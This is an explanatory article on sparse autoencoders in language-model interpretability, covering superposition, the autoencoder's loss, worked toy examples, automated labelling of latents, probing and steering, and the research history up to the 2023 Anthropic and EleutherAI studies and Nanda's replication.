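# Sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability: origins, progress and use in deployed systems

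## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it seemed necessary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as a language, a landmark or a type of programming error. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. Developers can inspect every number in a language model, but a training algorithm set those numbers, so nobody knows in advance what any of them means. Interest in the method has grown quickly since 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies in language processing alone. Researchers still disagree about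 how much the units explain.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers mostly follow the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

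A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token separately, and its hidden units are called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output sets how much of one fixed vector the layer adds to the stream. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

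An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer while it processes one token. In a large model, the list contains thousands of numbers. Researchers can take it from the residual stream or from the neurons of an MLP.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons looked like the natural thing to study. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to correspond to single concepts. There is no similar reason to expect this of the residual stream's individual coordinates, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons are also easy to experiment on, because researchers can record all of them at once and silence or stimulate any they like, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*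 points out.

Researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An observer who sees such a neuron activate learns very little about what the network has detected. In 2023 the problem seemed serious enough to require a different unit of analysis, although evidence from 2026 suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers then thought.

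The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It starts from the idea of a feature, a concept that the model is assumed to represent as a direction in the space of activations. When the concept is present, the activation contains a multiple of a fixed vector in that direction, and the size of the multiple gives the concept's strength. If all these directions were at right angles to each other, one could measure each feature without interference from the others. But a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such directions.

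Superposition relaxes that requirement. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, so a network can store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that any given feature is absent from almost every token, because few features are then active at once. A function such as ReLU can filter out much of the remaining noise. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn such arrangements. On this account, a polysemantic neuron responds to many features because their directions all have a component along that neuron's axis.

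Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks with so few active neurons that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which can occur at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The group concluded that redesigning language models to have neurons that each respond to a single feature would not work, and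 turned to decomposing the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, which has d numbers, into a code z, which has m numbers:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Each of the m entries of z is a latent. The encoder first subtracts b, a learned vector that serves as a baseline. Each latent then takes the dot product of the result with its own row of the matrix W_enc, which measures how far the activation points in that row's direction. It adds its own offset from c, and ReLU sets the latent to zero if the total is negative. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

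x_hat = b + Dz

The matrix D has one column for each latent, and every column is a direction in the space of activations. Together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder adds them up, each in proportion to its latent. Whatever part of x is missing from x_hat is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts W_enc, D, b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x_hat‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

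The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation, while the sum penalises activity in the code. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher λ turns more latents off and loses more of the activation. A lower λ keeps more of the activation but makes the code harder to read. The autoencoder could reduce the penalty without turning any latents off, by shrinking every latent and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. To prevent this, researchers either hold the columns at length one or include their length in the penalty.

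Researchers train the autoencoder on activations the language model produces as it processes ordinary text, without specifying which concepts the autoencoder should find. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. The language model does not change during this training.

If superposition holds, the model has more features than its activation has dimensions, so the dictionary needs more latents than dimensions to give each feature its own column. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the dictionaries have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, which is 8 or 32 times as many.

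With so many latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations faithfully without separating any concepts. It could assign two latents to each coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values, and copy every activation perfectly. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution because about half of the latents it uses would be active on every token. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. Recovering m unknown numbers from only d known ones normally has infinitely many answers, and requiring few active latents is a way to choose among them. Researchers measure sparsity with L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), L0 stayed below 300 for dictionaries of one million latents and more.

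Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee that its latents match the model's features. The loss rewards reconstructing the model's activations accurately with few active latents. Expecting those latents to correspond to human concepts relies on an assumption about how the model stores information.

### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what the method can and cannot recover. Three features lie in a two-dimensional plane, and their directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length one and are 120 degrees apart. According to Elhage and colleagues, this is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. The dictionary consists of exactly these three directions, the encoder takes the dot product of its input with each, and b and c are zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

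If only the first feature is present, the activation is d₁. The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns d₁ exactly, even though the three features share two dimensions.

Now suppose the first two features are both present, so the activation is d₁ + d₂. Its dot product with d₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the second feature contributes −0.5. The dot product with d₂ is also 0.5, for the same reason. The third dot product is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The resulting code, (0.5, 0.5, 0), identifies the right features but at half their true strength, so the decoder returns ½(d₁ + d₂), half of the activation.

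The encoder causes this failure, since the code (1, 1, 0) would have rebuilt the activation exactly. A slower procedure that searched for the best code could find it. Bricken and colleagues knew of such procedures but chose the simple encoder, partly for speed on very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot access. When all three features are present, however, no procedure can recover them, because their directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as if none were present.

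How well this arrangement works therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Among tokens with at least one feature, only about 1% have two or more. If each feature is instead present on half of tokens, that share rises to 57%, and the arrangement is close to useless.

Real activations have many more dimensions, so the overlaps are smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the plane. If their effects add up like random errors, fifty active features would shift the reading of another feature by roughly 0.11. A slightly negative offset in c can push most disturbances of that size below zero, where ReLU removes them. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the directions in a trained model are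 not random and related concepts tend to lie closer together.

### Labelling the latents

After training, each latent is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record where the latent is active, and look at the passages where it is strongest. Templeton and colleagues report that for one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, nearly all of those passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent was also weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

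No team can read passages for millions of latents, so language models now do most of this work. The approach dates to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and tested a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to latents. They recorded activity over 10 million tokens of text, then showed a language model 40 short passages for each latent, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a brief description. Another step checks the description on different passages, some of which activate the latent and some of which do not. There are several ways to run this check:

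- In simulation, the older test, a model uses the description to predict the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- Detection asks only whether a passage activates the latent anywhere.
- Fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it.

Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation, and each catches mistakes the other misses. A description that names the right word but misses the context in which it matters can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Checking a description can cost more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled 540 latents for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

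The choice of passages greatly affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that a model shown only the passages that activate a latent most strongly writes specific descriptions that don't fit the latent's weaker activations, while passages from the whole range can produce descriptions too vague to be useful. Some latents can't be described well by their inputs and are easier to label by their effect on the model's output. For example, one latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple common theme.

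A label is best treated as a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah and colleagues advise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported high error rates even for GPT-4's most confident descriptions of neurons. Latents can also be judged without written labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes tests that work directly from the passages, such as asking a judge to spot the one that does not belong.

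### Detecting and steering

A latent whose label has survived testing can serve as a detector. The encoder runs on each token, and the detector raises a flag when the latent passes some threshold. The older tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property, using examples that people have already sorted. An SAE probe is a similar classifier that reads latents instead of raw activations. Dictionaries are attractive because they may contain concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what its training examples define. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing any SAE probe with a raw-activation probe that has had the same information. They also warn that a latent can predict a property well even if the model doesn't use that latent.

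Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. With a sparse autoencoder, one changes the code from z to a new code z′, perhaps by setting one latent to zero or to a high value, and passes the result on to the later layers. The obvious way to do this is to replace the activation with the decoder's output, b + Dz′. But that also throws away the reconstruction error, and any change in the model's behaviour might come from the loss. The remedy is to add the error, x − (b + Dz), back in. The terms in b cancel and leave

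x + D(z′ − z)

If only one latent changes, this edit only adds a multiple of that latent's direction to the activation. A successful edit shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it without the edit. A very large edit may also push the activation into a range that never occurs naturally.

Keeping the error also has a drawback, which the three directions in the plane illustrate. Suppose the activation is d₁ + d₂, with code (0.5, 0.5, 0), and we try to delete the second feature by setting its latent to zero. Plain replacement would give ½d₁, which removes the second feature but also halves the first. Keeping the error gives d₁ + ½d₂, which preserves the first feature but leaves half of the second, because that half was in the reconstruction error. Running the encoder on the edited activation gives the code (0.75, 0, 0), so someone looking only at the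 latents would wrongly conclude that the second feature was gone.

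## From sparse coding to the first transformer experiments, 1996 to 2022

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. Each simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to an edge or bar at a particular position, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether similar units would arise in a system that describes natural scenes with only a few active units at a time.

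They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on. They then looked for the patterns and weights that minimise

E = ‖I − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ[S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …]

where σ is a scaling constant. These are the same two terms as in the loss of a modern sparse autoencoder. The function S charges more when activity spreads over many weights than when a few weights carry it. Olshausen and Field tried three versions, including the absolute value, and got similar results with each. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, their system had no encoder. For every patch, an iterative procedure searched for the best weights while the patterns stayed fixed. The patterns then moved a small step in the direction that reduced the average loss.

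The training data came from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. After about 400,000 patches, 192 patterns that started out random had stabilized, and the vast majority were small, oriented edges. On average, their length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for real simple cells. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly resembled no known cell.

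The objective contained nothing about edges, so sparsity alone had produced units that biologists already knew. Interpretability researchers hope for the same from language models, but they have nothing like the recordings from real cells to check their results against. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped.

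Olshausen and Field's 1996 dictionary had fewer patterns than an image patch has pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) turned to overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have overcomplete dictionaries too.

### When a sparse code can be recovered

Engineers developed faster ways to learn dictionaries, mainly for compressing and cleaning up images. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, alternates between finding a sparse code for every example and updating the dictionary one column at a time. In 2009 Mairal and colleagues introduced an online method that updates the dictionary after each small batch, so the full dataset no longer has to fit in memory.

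Mathematicians worked on the related question of when an activation determines its sparse code, given a known dictionary. In 2003, Donoho and Elad gave a guarantee based on μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two dictionary columns of length one. If fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) columns are active, no other code with as few active columns fits the data, and minimising the sum of the absolute weights finds the right code. For the three directions in the plane from the previous section, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers only codes with one active feature. With two active features, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so a code with a single negative entry fits equally well. Sparse autoencoders rule out that alternative by forbidding negative entries.

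This guarantee covers the worst case and is very strict. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair has a dot product of about 0.09, which limits the guarantee to five active features. Compressed sensing, a field that grew quickly from 2006, showed that recovery typically works with many more active features. The number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n grows roughly as k log(n/k). For random dictionaries, a common version of this rule is 2k ln(n/k), which gives about 650 dimensions for 50 active features out of 32,768.

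These results don't transfer directly to language models. They assume the dictionary is known, but an interpretability researcher has to learn it from the same data. They also rely on a search for the best code, which a sparse autoencoder's encoder doesn't perform.

### Words, sentences and transformer layers

Language researchers first applied these tools to word vectors, lists of a few hundred numbers that a model learns for each word from the contexts where it appears. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted existing vectors into longer ones that were mostly zeros. The sparse vectors did better than the originals on benchmark tasks, and people found their individual dimensions easier to interpret.

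In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) offered a reason why such a decomposition might work. They argued that an ambiguous word's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. The senses of "tie", for example, include a piece of clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. They recovered many such senses by sparse coding, using about 2,000 shared directions and at most five for each word.

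Lamsiyah and colleagues also count sparse sentence vectors as a precedent for today's autoencoders. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 and found them easier to interpret than dense ones on film dialogue and image descriptions. Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues then turned to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), learning a dictionary of directions from the internal activations of BERT, a Google language model. Some directions distinguished the senses of a word, while others corresponded to sentence patterns or connections between distant parts of a text.

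By 2021 researchers had already decomposed a transformer's activations into sparse, readable directions. The reasons this didn't start a research programme are partly guesswork. Word and sentence vectors summarise a text, so decomposing them reveals little about how a network computes. Yun and colleagues did work inside a transformer, but presented their method as a visualisation tool. The researchers most concerned about polysemantic neurons also had another remedy in mind. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) expected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterwards.

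### Toy Models of Superposition

In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to expect overcomplete dictionaries inside neural networks. The superposition hypothesis had grown partly out of work on neurons in image models, but according to a 2026 argument, researchers had misread that evidence. Nobody knows the true features of a large model, so Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on features they had invented.

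Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the input into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the model's direction for one feature. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by a fixed importance weight, because some features help a real model's predictions more than others. The design is roughly a sparse autoencoder in reverse, since it packs many features into few dimensions.

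In one experiment the group gave the model two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

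Storing two features in one dimension shows why ReLU matters. The model can use the dimension for the first feature alone and always output the average value of the second, or it can store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). With opposite directions, if only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are present, they partly cancel, and the error on each equals the smaller of the two values.

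Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. For two equally important features, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 if the model reserves the dimension for one of them and p²/3 if both share it. Of these two options, sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the threshold drops to 16%, because sharing makes the model less accurate on the important feature in order to represent the minor one. Elhage and colleagues found similar abrupt switches in trained networks and called them phase changes.

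They then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As sparsity increased, the features organised themselves into small groups, and each group had its own dimensions at right angles to those of the others. The groups had regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
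| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel one another. The features in these experiments were independent, unlike real ones. When the group made features occur together, the model tended to store them at right angles, or side by side if it lacked room. Sometimes it merged two such features into one direction, and no later decomposition can separate them. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other.

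The group also found that networks can compute with features in superposition, not just store them. It trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks did this approximately, using neurons that each served several features.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The experiments show that superposition happens in small networks under natural conditions, but give only indirect evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that its geometry would.

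They saw three ways out:

- Build models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on hidden activity was enough, at the price of a higher loss. They expected the price to be large in a language model, which stores many very rare features.
- Train an ordinary model and look for an overcomplete dictionary afterwards. This leaves the model's performance alone, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. They pictured data from millions of neurons over billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer.
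- Combine the two, by changing the model just enough to make its features easier to extract.

### The attempt to design superposition away

Anthropic had already tried to build a model with less superposition three months earlier. Its softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the usual non-linear function in the MLP and makes the neurons of a layer compete. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share:

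SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If one neuron receives 4 and three others receive 0, the 4 passes through almost unchanged. If four neurons each receive 1, each outputs only ¼. A feature therefore keeps its strength if a single neuron represents it and loses strength if it is spread over many.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, as expected if models benefit from superposition. The group removed this penalty by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size. Team members then inspected 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%.

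In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the neurons of larger models may represent subtler concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

The normalisation step was a more basic problem. SoLU divides every neuron's output by the same total, and the normalisation step then rescales the outputs, which cancels that division completely. The next layer can therefore recover a pattern that SoLU had weakened. The group suspected that some features had moved to single neurons while others survived in small activations, where they were even harder to find. The test could not detect this because it covered only strong activations. The group later became pessimistic about the test for the same reason, especially for comparing architectures.

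### Recovering known features

In December 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. The three researchers looked for a dictionary of features in an already trained model. They wanted to know whether a plain autoencoder with one hidden layer and a sparsity penalty could find features in superposition without the more elaborate algorithms.

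They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation combined an average of five of them at random strengths. An autoencoder with 512 latents received only these combinations. To score it, the team matched each true direction with the most similar column of the dictionary, measured the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged the results, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

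To the team's slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when the sparsity penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could learn the wrong directions and still reconstruct the data well. Recovery remained good with up to eight times as many latents as true features.

With a real model there are no true directions to compare against, so the Conjecture team looked for other signs that the dictionary size and penalty were right:

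- Dead latents, which never become active, appeared when the dictionary was larger than the number of true features or the penalty was too high.
- As the penalty increased, both parts of the loss stayed roughly level over some range and then changed abruptly. Recovery was good where the two level stretches overlapped.
- Dictionaries of different sizes agreed with each other. Any dictionary with enough latents should find the same true features, while one that is too small has to blend or omit some. Agreement with larger dictionaries should therefore peak when the smaller one is the right size, and on the artificial data it did.

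The artificial data were a fairly easy test, with only twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, but none tended to appear together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) later reported a case in which autoencoders trained on the activations of small networks learned combinations of features instead of the true ones. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty didn't help.

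The team then tried their method on MLP activations from a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, where the signs were no longer clear. They found no dead latents even with 102,400 latents for 1,024 neurons. The level stretches were hard to see, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The dictionaries might have been too small or the training too short, or real features might not have fixed directions. The team took the absence of dead latents as very weak evidence that the layer held more than 100,000 features, and warned that decomposing a large model might cost more than training it.

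Sharkey later regretted publishing that number because many readers took it too seriously. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. The team had also mistakenly divided the sparsity penalty in the loss by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew. This made the right settings harder to find and helps explain why larger dictionaries had seemed to need larger penalties.

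## The first features found in language models, 2023

In September and October 2023, two groups reported that sparse autoencoders could find readable latents in real language models. One group, from EleutherAI and several smaller organisations, included Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the Conjecture report. The other was from Anthropic. They studied different parts of different models and reached similar conclusions. A member of the first group compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* and regarded the overlap as a form of replication.

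### Two Pythia models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Training a sparse autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

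The team scored the latents with the simulation test. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent, and GPT-3.5 predicted the latent's activity on ten other passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The team scored four other sets of directions in the same way: the stream's coordinates, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data least resemble a bell curve.

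In the early layers the latents scored far higher than any of the alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that latents in late layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. ICA was also fitted to less data. One of the researchers put the difference at 10 to 50 times in the discussion under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the team's announcement of the paper.

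The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In the MLP layers, where latents were compared with neurons, many latents were again more interpretable. But a large share of the latents died. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, so the team could not reliably get an overcomplete dictionary from these layers.

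In the second test, the team tried to use latents to locate the cause of a behaviour. In the task, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives someone a snack, and the model has to supply Bob's name. The team ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and saved the latents' values. It then ran the original sentence, switched a few latents at one layer to their saved values, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. An automated search chose which latents to switch first.

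At layer 11, switching latents brought the predictions as close as switching principal components did, with fewer edits and a smaller total edit size. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close as less sparse ones, because the information about Bob that they had missed stayed in the activation. The team reported no comparison with ICA on this task, although ICA had been the strongest competing method in the scoring test.

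Some latents were quite narrow. One was active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model assigned to a following "s". Two others were active on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't".

### A one-layer model and 8 billion activations

Bricken and colleagues examined a much smaller model more closely. Their transformer had a single layer, a 128-dimensional stream and 512 neurons. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* estimates that it had about 200,000 parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the Pythia models. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear, so researchers can list the next tokens that it makes more likely.

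The group trained its autoencoders on the neurons' activations. It used 8 billion training examples, compared with the other team's 10 million, and found that more data made the latents look sharper. It also reset dead latents four times during training, pointing them toward activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 latents, of which the group set aside 460 that were dead or almost never active.

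Adam Jermyn did the human ratings without knowing whether the examples came from a latent or a neuron. The examples came from equal bands across the whole range of activation strengths, while the SoLU test had used only strong activations. Jermyn scored each interpretation from 0 to 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted next tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

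Jermyn scored 412 bands of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron got 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median band from a latent got 12. The difference is very large, but it rests on the judgement of one person, who co-wrote the paper. The interpretations fitted bands of weak activation less well than bands of strong activation.

Automated tests supported the same conclusion. Claude used each latent's description to judge which tokens the latent would promote, and was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

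As a control, the group shuffled the weights of its transformer, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained another autoencoder on the result. Human raters favoured the latents from the intact model, but the median score in the automated test of predicting activity was higher for the shuffled one. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", which made them trivially easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later raised a broader doubt about such scores.

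### One latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues tested a few latents much more extensively, and acknowledged choosing ones that were easy to check. Arabic characters, for example, occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a simple program can estimate whether a token belongs to Arabic text.

The first test measured specificity, or how often the script is present when the latent is active. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% at high values, so treating any activation as a sign of Arabic would lead to a fair number of mistakes.

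The latent's sensitivity, meaning how often it is active when the script is present, was weaker. It was not active on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different latent was. When the tokeniser had split a character into two tokens, the original latent was active only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's output.

The group then looked at the latent's effect on the output and found that the tokens it promoted most were mainly pieces of Arabic characters. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Fixing it at its highest observed value made the model write Arabic after a list of the numbers from 1 to 10. These results are stronger evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them.

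No single neuron was equivalent to the Arabic latent. The latent's direction had sizeable components on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying the model neuron by neuron would probably never have noticed a unit for Arabic.

Finally, the group trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, and trained a separate autoencoder on it. The closest latent in the second autoencoder had a correlation of 0.91 with the original. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The group acknowledged that this was a minimal test of whether features are universal, since the two models had the same design and training data.

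### Feature splitting

The Arabic latent was one of several that responded to Arabic text, and larger dictionaries divided such features among more latents. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their main example was base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

The dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, which was active throughout such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The group explained the digit latent by the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits into one token. The token after a single-digit token therefore can't begin with a digit, and the latent's effect on the output reflected this. The third latent responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The group worked this out after someone noticed its strong response to "ICAgICAg", a token that decodes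 to six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more latents for base64.

The group's preferred explanation was that the model has clusters of similar features pointing in similar directions. A small dictionary has to cover each cluster with one broad latent, while a larger one can separate the features within it. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than the Conjecture team had assumed, because a small dictionary still gives a usable summary. But the splitting didn't follow a neat tree, and some latents merged as others split.

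The group also raised the possibility that some latents might not match features in the model. One of its larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Suppose the model stores "the" and "physics" as two separate features at right angles, each with strength 1. Two latents could represent them with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with strength √2, rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with a latent for "the in physics", even if the model has no such feature.

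Bricken and colleagues thought the combinations were at least partly real. A model that stored the two features separately could only add their effects, promoting words that follow "the" and words common in physics. A combined feature can promote exactly the words that follow "the" in a physics paper. Splitting later turned out to have a drawback, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding in some of the cases it seems to cover.

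### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core experiment on an open one-layer transformer with 2,048 neurons. Nanda trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and released the autoencoders and code with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*.

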